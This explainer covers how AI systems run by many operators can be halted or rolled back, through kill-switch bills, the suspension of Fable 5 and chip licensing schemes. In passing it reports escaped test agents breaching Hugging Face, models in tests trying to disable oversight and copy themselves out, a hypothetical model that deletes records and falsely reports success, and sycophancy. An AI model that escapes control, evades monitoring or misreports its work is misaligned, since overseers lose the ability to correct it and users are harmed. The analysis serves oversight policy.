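# How to halt or roll back an AI system run by many operators

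## What stopping and restoring mean when many parties run an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has many operators when separate companies, states or individuals run all or part of it on machines that each of them controls. No single operator can then switch off the whole system. Stopping it is difficult because somebody has to find every machine, and because some owners will have reasons to keep theirs running. Members of the US Congress introduced several bills for an AI "kill switch" in 2026, mostly with the large AI companies in mind. Networks without a common owner, such as the internet and blockchains, raised similar problems much earlier and have a longer record of stoppages and repairs.

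A modern AI system is built around a trained model. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The developer is the party that trained the model, and an operator is a party that runs it; one company can be both. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and hardware large enough to hold them can run the model without asking the developer. Halting a system means stopping it from computing or acting, either temporarily or permanently. Rolling it back means returning it to an earlier version or recorded state, which is possible only if someone kept a checkpoint, a saved copy from which the system can restart.

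### Four arrangements

In the most centralised case, several operators offer a model but all of them answer to one developer. The American company Anthropic, for example, offers its model Claude Fable 5 through its own services and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced access through its own service, Amazon Bedrock, and through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It needed the cloud providers' help to do so. AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke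 Access To Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic reopened its own services on 1 July and promised to restore access on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports the results of scanning the internet for 293 days for machines running Ollama, a free program for using such models on one's own hardware. The scans found 175,108 machines in 130 countries, many of them on home and telecom networks. This count is rough and could be too high or too low, because more than a third of the machines appeared only once, and the scans would miss any machine left on Ollama's private default setting. Each machine's operator can have a complete copy of a model, and the developer has no connection to any of these operators. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do and the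 publisher of downloaded weights cannot: monitor use, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

A swarm is a network of independently owned machines that each hold part of a model and run or train it together. A model consists of layers, so the machine with the early layers can do its share of the calculation and pass the intermediate results to the machine with the next layers. If several machines hold each part, any one of them can drop out. Existing projects only partly fit this description. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes startups that trained models of about ten billion weights on processors on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Their methods train several full copies side by side and merge the changes at intervals (every 38 minutes in one run), so some participants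 still hold the whole model. No training protocol was fully decentralised by 2025, though some of the startups aimed for that. The runs were resilient, because the network reorganises itself and takes on a replacement when a processor fails.

The last arrangement is a population of agents. An agent is a program that uses a model to take actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or making purchases. Many users run agents on many different models, and one agent's output becomes another's input. The Indian Express (2026) reported such exchanges in that year's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, where escaped OpenAI test agents shared information through improvised message boards. A single company ran those agents, but when thousands of users run them, no one has a list of the participants.

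### What there is to stop or restore

*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a shutdown can happen at many levels, from the chip to the network connection. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control there, who may not be the developer. The table applies this scheme to the four arrangements and shows who controls five components in each.

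| Component | Hosted model | Copied open-weight model | Swarm | Population of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developer and a few clouds | Each operator, or the cloud it rents from | Each participant, for its own machine | Users and the hosts of their models |
| Serving software, which loads the weights and screens requests | Developer and clouds | Each operator | Each participant, in a version compatible with the others | Model hosts; users control the agent program |
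| Weights | Developer, with its clouds | Every operator, in full | Each participant, in part | Whoever hosts each model |
| Memory and task state | Developer, clouds and customers | Each operator | Scattered among participants and users | Each user, with traces in other agents' memories |
| Credentials for outside accounts and tools | Customers and the services that issued them | Operators and the issuing services | Users and the issuing services | Users and the issuing services |

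The sixth item is the effects the system has already had on the world, which are outside the system in every arrangement. Once a payment has reached someone's bank or an email has reached someone's inbox, only that institution or person can reverse it.

### Five acts under one name

The phrase "kill switch" covers at least five acts. The simplest is pausing computation, which stops the processors but leaves the weights on disk. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who thought this was easy in one place ("You literally unplug a cable") but almost impossible worldwide.

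Cutting access closes a route to or from the machines but leaves them running. Anthropic closed the route between users and a model in June 2026. An operator could also close the route between an agent and its tools. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The agent might still be computing somewhere, but it could no longer use the accounts those credentials open.

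Replacing a version means switching to different weights or serving software. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had reached everyone by Friday the 25th, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this with the model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had published. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, because existing copies would have stayed in use.

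Restoring a state means restoring the work in progress and the stored memory, which are separate from the weights. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, sessions already running on it ended in an error and new ones went to another model, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report. Bringing the model back in July did not by itself restore a half-finished task. OpenAI found that the memory ChatGPT keeps about a user had in some cases made GPT-4o's flattery worse, and returning to older weights does not by itself clean that memory.

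Undoing effects is the hardest of the five and the least achievable in a single step. OpenAI's rollback changed the answers people got from then on, but did nothing about the advice they had received or acted on over the previous days.

These acts can also interfere with one another. An abrupt pause may destroy the task state needed for a later restoration. If an operator restores last week's memory but keeps the faulty weights, the same fault is likely to come back.

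### A fault found on a Monday

Suppose that on a Monday a researcher discovers a fault in a model that offices use for routine work. When instructed to tidy a company's records, the model sometimes deletes records it should keep, then outputs a message that the job is complete.

If the model is hosted, the researcher needs to convince only one company, the developer. The developer can block the risky type of request the same day, ask its cloud providers to do the same, and switch everyone to an older version, perhaps by Tuesday or Wednesday if the GPT-4o case is a fair guide. Customers still have to find out which records are missing and recover them from their own backups, because the developer cannot do that for them.

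The developer of a copied open-weight model can publish a warning and a corrected version, but each operator then has to hear the news, believe it, and install the replacement. People who had altered the model would have to redo their changes on the new weights. Sites such as Hugging Face can take down the faulty files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a real barrier for casual users, but not for anyone who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere. Outsiders could not contact every operator. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of the hosts it saw, depending on the method. Some cloud companies could disable the rented machines they identified, but there is often no equivalent for a computer in someone's home.

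In a swarm, where each participant holds part of the model, no participant can fix the model alone, and one who leaves in protest changes little because the network finds a replacement. The participants can stop the model only if they agree to stop or if enough of them leave that nobody holds some part of it. Replacing the model with a corrected version is harder, because layers from different versions generally don't work together, so every participant has to load its part of the new version at about the same time. Somebody also has to produce the corrected version, and if nobody has the whole model, the participants have to do that together too.

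The most people must act when the system is a population of agents. Each user would have to stop their own agents that run on the faulty model. The model's host could cut off all of those agents at once, but no others. Services that the agents log into could revoke their credentials. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends roughly this approach, giving every agent workload its own identity and limiting its access or, if necessary, revoking it. By Monday, though, some agents will have passed on the false message that the records were in order. Other agents, on sound models, will have stored it and acted on it, and their users will have no reason to suspect anything.

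### How a blockchain keeps one record

Operators who do not trust one another already use blockchains to keep, and sometimes repair, a common state. A blockchain is a record, usually of payments, with copies kept on many independent machines. In the common voting design, operators called validators check each proposed batch of entries against the rules and vote on it. The batch becomes final once a quorum approves it, typically more than two thirds of the votes. This threshold prevents two conflicting batches from both becoming final. With 100 validators holding one vote each, up to 33 of them dishonest, and a quorum of 67, any two quorums share at least 34 members. At least one of those members is honest, and an honest validator never votes for two conflicting batches. A minority can also halt the blockchain, because if 34 validators go offline, the other 66 cannot finalise anything. Each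 batch also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. To change the rules or return to an earlier state, operators have to install new software, which is called a fork. If nearly all of them install it, the record continues under the new rules. If only some do, it splits into two records with a shared past, and each side regards its own as the real one.

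### Four views and where they part

Some legislators and researchers would make the developer responsible for stopping a system. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Others would build the switch into the chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a signal that every data-centre chip must receive each minute to keep working, which would also reach operators who ignore the developer. Advocates of prevention argue that the decision has to come before release because nobody can recall a widely copied system. Others would leave the decision to the operators, some because they consider a central switch impractical. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch was like trying to shut down the internet globally.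 Others see the lack of a central switch as an advantage, as in protocol learning, a plan for many parties to train a model together without any of them holding all of it.

Much of the dispute depends on whether operators still rely on something that somebody can cut off. Shutdown duties and chip switches work only if they do. Kryś and colleagues argue that running even an open-weight model at scale takes specialised computing, most of it in large clusters, but that a true peer-to-peer network might remove this dependence. Leaving matters to the operators makes sense as a safety measure only if they can stop together in time and will then all accept a corrected version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that acceptance. Whichever view is right, it also matters whether anyone can return the system to an earlier state, because that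 determines how much a late halt can still save. The case for prevention is strongest if none of these four conditions holds.

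## The case for shutdown duties on developers, enforced by governments

A few companies train the most capable AI models and run them on servers they own or rent from large cloud providers. Supporters of shutdown duties conclude that each of these companies should have to keep a working means of stopping its models, and that a government should be able to order the company to use it. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, put both ideas into the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. They introduced it in response to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents that month.

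AI companies may well have off switches already, but no US law requires them to. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made this point in a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In the same release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If a model might resist a shutdown, someone has to build the means of stopping it before an emergency. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network also expected a commercial benefit. He compared the switch to a car's brakes and argued that developers who can stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers for riskier work. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, called the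 bill a step in the right direction, suggesting that he supports it but does not think it is enough.

### Measures short of a full shutdown

The heading of the bill's main section includes the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term goes back to *Deployment Corrections* (2023) by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They assumed that tests before release would miss some dangers. Users may find ways to extend a model months after its release, and some faults appear only when the model interacts with other systems. A developer that controls access to its model can then restrict that access in steps, choosing measures that fit the danger and disrupt as few customers as possible.

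In one of their invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts a customer can send per hour, which makes programs that run the model in a loop practical for the first time. Journalists later find that people used these programs to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the hourly limit for everyone except critical customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts it again some months later. In another case, attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters on a different company's hosted model faster than its staff can repair them. That company withdraws its model completely. It makes no exception for approved customers because the attackers could break into their accounts.

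The table lists these measures alongside the bill's provisions. Only some of the provisions are firm requirements. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would write the detailed rules, would have to consider the rest but could leave them out.

| Measure in *Deployment Corrections* | Example | Counterpart in the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocking a group, or admitting only approved customers | Suspending an account, user or pattern of use (required) |
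| Limiting frequency of access | A cap on prompts per hour | Throttling output, user access or computing power (to be considered) |
| Restricting capabilities | Filtering outputs, or limiting how far the model can act alone | Disabling or restricting a capability (to be considered) |
| Restricting uses | A ban on high-stakes applications | No separate measure |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, cutting power or destroying the model | Stopping inference, ending user access, shutting down (required) |
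| Fallback for customers | An earlier model, ordinary software or human staff | Moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version (to be considered) |

So the bill would require developers to be able to stop a model, but might let them decide whether to keep the ability to go back to an earlier version.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu's office published a print of the AI Kill Switch Act dated ten days before its introduction. Under that text, an AI system is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and, with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous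 calendar year. The text exempts anyone who runs or shares the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the capabilities marked as required in the table. The companies would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that deals with computer security. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would send orders for the companies to carry out and would get no direct access to their servers.

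The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident", and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds need not have harmed anyone:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
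- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Events during structured testing do not count, and the incident must already have happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another supporter, described the bill as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". His description is broader than the bill's text. Evidence of a credible risk could trigger the graduated measures, if the Secretary chose to put them in the rules, but not an emergency order.

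A company that receives an order must carry it out in proportion to the incident. It must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of how the system has been running. This rules out destroying the model, the most drastic option in *Deployment Corrections*, so that investigators can examine the system and the company can restart it. As far as practicable, the company must also notify every operator and user of the order and its likely effect on them. It then confirms to the Secretary that it has complied, and officials check this through audits, telemetry or on-site inspections.

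The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that corrects a trivial violation or a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it is not penalized.

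The bill does less to ensure that the switch works before anyone needs it. The Secretary could investigate and would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, but the only compulsory audit comes after a company has confirmed that it obeyed an order. A company could therefore conclude from its own checks that its switch works, then discover in an emergency that it doesn't.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

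The US government had already stopped two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without such a law, through its June 2026 order to Anthropic about foreign nationals. The models had been out for three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June without specific details of the security concern. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic announced the suspension the same day.

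The Commerce Department used export law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Under the letter, giving a foreign national access to the models counted as an export, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic still would not have known each user's nationality. O'Brien and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but that the people who use those customers' products are harder to identify unless the companies check identities and share the data. If a developer cannot tell its users apart, an order aimed at some of them can become a shutdown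 for everyone.

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

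By then Anthropic had addressed the government's concern about a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious such bypasses are.

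One letter to one developer had stopped a hosted service worldwide, but how much this improved safety is less clear. Anthropic tested other models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the finding is right, people could still get the same ability from other models after the order.

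The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered this episode, although Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to it because the government had to use an export law "awkwardly". A user who gets around a model's safeguards through prompting does not clearly fit any of the bill's triggers unless serious damage follows. Lieu and Moran could add a trigger for dangerous misuse, but officials would then have to judge how dangerous a bypass is, which was already in dispute in June.

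### Where the proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act has not become law. On 6 August Lieu told CNBC that Congress should pass it in 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. Its sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, tried to advance it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

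California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made the largest developers build a kill switch, and signed a milder transparency law the next year. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his later change of mind to public alarm over AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a kill switch that independent organisations would continually verify. The order did not itself impose a switch.

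The resulting recommendations go further than the federal bill in some respects. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials could act on compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The recommendations are not yet binding, and California's legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December.

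The European Union already has a comparable power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling it for organisations that already have it. Unlike the US bill, the Act has no revenue threshold, and it covers providers that give their models away. A publisher of downloadable weights can therefore receive such a request, although it may be unable to disable copies that others have downloaded.

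### Due process and dependent services

Much of the criticism of the June order concerned how the government made the decision. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warned that "one-off, private directives" leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat, and noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic. The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but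 wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can reply that it would provide much of that process, with defined triggers, a report to Congress on every order, and court review. The Act would not fully address the complaint about secrecy, because the Secretary would not have to publish orders and the information companies submit would be exempt from public-records laws.

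Companies may also object that an appeal would not suspend the order. The rule makes sense if the danger is real, since a week of argument with the model still running could defeat the order's purpose. But a mistaken order could take a service away from hundreds of millions of people while the company appeals. California's panel also recommended orders that take effect at once, but would expressly let developers ask a court for a temporary injunction. The federal text has no such provision. Adding one would do little to weaken the orders, because a judge could still refuse to lift one when the danger looked serious.

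A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the question of business continuity when the bill appeared. O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, so neither had built up many dependent users. Withdrawal becomes harder the longer a model has been in service and the more critical its uses are. A company that acts first may also lose customers to less cautious competitors. This is a reason to prefer a legal duty to a voluntary one, since the law would bind those competitors too.

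O'Brien and colleagues would have developers and customers prepare by agreeing on fallbacks in their contracts, and critical customers would keep access for as long as that was safe. The federal bill would cover part of this by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems, earlier versions and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An earlier version helps only if it lacks the fault. In June, Anthropic found in tests that its older models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, so moving customers to one of them would not have removed the ability that worried the government.

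Paul objected to the breadth of Kennedy's bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill largely avoids this problem because its thresholds exclude nearly every company that merely uses AI. They also exclude most operators of a widely copied model.

### A thousand small hosts

Suppose a developer uses $300 million worth of computing power to build a model and publishes the weights. A thousand small companies download them and sell access, each earning $2 million a year. The model is a covered technology because it cost more than $100 million to develop. Every host operates it and offers it to the public, but none earns the $500 million that would make it a covered entity. Together the hosts earn $2 billion, but the bill combines revenue only for companies under common control. None of the hosts would have to maintain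 a switch, and the Secretary could not order any of them to stop.

The developer would probably fall outside the bill too. If it only publishes the weights, it neither operates a hosted service nor earns revenue from one, and a download does not look much like a "programmatic interface". If it also runs a large hosted service, the bill applies, but it is unclear what the developer must be able to shut down. A duty limited to its own service would let the thousand hosts keep running the model, while a duty covering every copy would be impossible to meet once the developer published the weights. The second reading would turn a shutdown duty into a ban on open release by large companies, which should not depend on how a regulator interprets one phrase.

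The Secretary could widen the definitions, and would have to revisit them within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. One factor to consider is how a developer makes the weights available, so a rule aimed at open-weight models is conceivable. Another is the burden on small businesses, which weighs against covering the hosts. The Secretary could not change the exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use. Even if a new rule covered all thousand hosts, officials would have to find each of them, send a thousand orders and verify a thousand shutdowns. A fine of $20 million a day, ten times what such a host earns in a year, would frighten hosts within reach of US courts but do little about those in countries that do not cooperate.

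Supporters of shutdown duties might answer that they never meant the duties to solve this problem. Lieu spoke on CNBC of advanced "closed-weight models", which developers keep on servers they control, and such models were behind the incidents that prompted the bill. This defence is fair as long as the most dangerous models stay closed. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes California's recommendations, which include coordination with cloud providers and tests of whether a model can copy itself to other servers. But the panel conceded that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. O'Brien and colleagues had excluded open-source models from their scheme for the same reason, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable", and advised developers of the most capable models to keep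 control of access from the start.

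## The case for a switch built into AI chips

Each of those thousand small hosts needs processors to run its copy of the model, and very few companies can make the most capable processors. A switch inside the processor would work even if the host ignored both its government and the model's developer. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that this is practical because the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a small group of allied countries. If those countries agreed, every new advanced AI chip could carry the switch, wherever the buyer lived.

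### The soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a worldwide version in his essay *d/acc* (2025). His first choice was to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. The world would use this "soft pause" when near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked a catastrophe and people needed time to prepare.

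Buterin proposed that manufacturers add a small trusted chip to all industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same three signatures would work for every chip in the world, so nobody could keep one data centre running without keeping all of them running. Buterin wanted this because he thought militaries were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

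A universal signature would also pause far more than the model at fault. If a thousand hosts were running the faulty office model described earlier, the signers could stop it only by stopping nearly every other large model too, along with any medical or scientific work on the same kind of chip. That much disruption might be justified to prevent a catastrophe, but not to save some company records.

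### How a renewable licence works

CNAS proposed a more selective mechanism, an operating licence that a manufacturer or regulator renews periodically for each chip. Researchers call this offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licences to temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of computing.

The scheme relies on digital signatures. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and the chip contains a matching public key. The chip can use the public key to check that a message came from the holder of the private key. Nobody can forge a message with the public key, so even an owner who took the chip apart and read everything in it could not write a valid licence.

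Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, spread across it. Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a long random number.
2. The chip's owner sends this number to the signer, normally over the internet.
3. If the signer approves, it returns a licence, a signed message that is valid only for that number. An old licence is useless because the next random number will be different.
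4. The block checks the signature against the public key in its circuits and, if the signature is genuine, raises the allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its own small share of the chip's work, such as routing data, and the chip as a whole can no longer compute correctly.

The licence therefore expires after a set amount of work, not on a set date. An earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), gives the example of a licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, a busy chip would use up this licence in just under seven days.

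A chip built to Petrie's 2024 design reports an error and stops computing if no new licence arrives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a less severe version from RAND, in which the chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. In both cases, the operator may lose any work it has not saved in a checkpoint.

The switch doesn't repair the faulty model, so the operators can start it again once the signers issue new licences. Petrie suggests that future licences might allow chips to run only particular weights. The signers could then restart the chips only for a corrected version, but he leaves this to later work.

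### Stopping by default

An ordinary "off" command works only if it reaches the chip. As Petrie points out, there is no reliable way to send one to a chip in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. A renewable licence avoids this problem because the chip stops if the signers don't renew it. An owner who hides a chip from the signers also prevents it from receiving new licences.

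Suppose that 950 of the thousand hosts agree to stop running a dangerous model. Without a switch, the other 50 keep running it, and anyone who still wants the model can use those hosts. With licences, those 50 run out of allowance within about a week, even if they disagree with the decision. The signers have to agree for the model to keep running, and under Buterin's rule any one of them can end that agreement, so a halt no longer requires the consent of a thousand operators. A blockchain with a two-thirds quorum also halts when enough validators stop participating, but its validators are the operators themselves, whereas with licences a few outside bodies would decide for everyone. Those bodies would have roughly as much control over copied models as Anthropic had over Fable 5 in June 2026.

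Weekly licences delay a halt by up to seven days, because the signers may decide to halt the system just after they have signed. A week could be too long if an AI system spreads from machine to machine in hours. The signal that Mark Nitzberg suggested, which chips would have to receive every minute, would remove most of the delay, but a network failure of a few minutes would also stop the chips. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or, if necessary, carry the messages on a storage device.

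In his 2024 paper, Petrie warned that owners might save licences and use them to keep chips running after a halt. He suggested that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. Buterin's universal signatures would make that check difficult to enforce, because the signers could not withhold them from a single owner. Someone who left a chip idle for a year might collect 52 weekly authorisations and then run it for a year after everyone else had stopped, unless the chip had a clock that its owner could not alter. Leaving expensive chips idle costs a lot of money, so this is a bigger worry with a determined state than with an ordinary company.

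### Accidental halts

A system that stops unless three bodies act every week will sometimes stop because one of them made a mistake. Suppose that each signer fails to sign in 0.1 percent of weeks, or about once in 19 years. The three signers must provide 156 signatures a year, and the chance that they provide all of them is 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 86 percent. That leaves about a 14 percent chance each year that most of the world's AI hardware stops by accident.

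Requiring only two of the three signatures nearly removes this risk, since two signers would have to fail in the same week. The chance of that is about three in a million each week, or 0.02 percent a year. But two signers would then have to agree to stop anything on purpose.

| Signatures required | Signers who must refuse to cause a halt | Private keys a thief needs to keep chips running | Yearly chance of an accidental halt |
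|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | About 14 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | About 0.02 percent |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 | About 1 in 19 million |

These figures optimistically assume that the signers fail independently. A war or a shared software fault could stop two of them from signing at the same time. If that happened in one week in 10,000, it would add about 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk under the two-of-three rule, roughly thirty times the risk from independent failures.

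The signers could also keep the three-of-three rule but issue a two-week licence every week. An accidental halt would then happen only if the signers failed to provide all three signatures two weeks in a row. If failures in different weeks are independent, the chance of this is about 0.05 percent a year. Any one signer could still stop the chips, but stopping them could take up to 14 days. Under any of these rules, an accidental halt would often be short because a late signer can still sign. Even a few hours could do harm in a hospital that depends on AI, though.

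### Old chips, home computers and tampering

A switch built into future chips would not affect the chips already in data centres. Petrie's 2024 design was meant to add one to these chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. From public documents, he thought that the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, already had the necessary security features. It runs only firmware with a valid signature, and it can block a return to older versions. He estimated that a fairly robust licensing system would take six months to develop. Owners would still have to install the update, and those who wanted to avoid a switch could refuse. Governments could make the update compulsory, or Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty, but neither measure would do much about smuggled chips.

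New hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If manufacturers started in December 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The old chips' share of the world's AI computing power would shrink each year if the total kept growing. If the total doubled every year and every new chip had the switch, the old chips would supply at most an eighth of it after three years and a sixteenth after four. Buterin's 90 percent would become possible during the fourth year.

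Buterin left out consumer hardware because he did not want kill switches in people's laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog post, argues that this leaves only a small gap. The post defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which either the United States or China could halt the chips in data centres at any time. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones do not contain anything like it. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on such devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

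This answer works well for training but less well for models that people have already copied. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, and many of the machines that SentinelLABS found running Ollama were on home networks. A soft pause would leave those machines running. Buterin called the pause a temporary stopgap because he expected laptops to be able to do a supercomputer's work about five years later. If he is right, laptops in 2032, the earliest that the new chips are likely to be widespread, will be able to do what needs a supercomputer in 2027.

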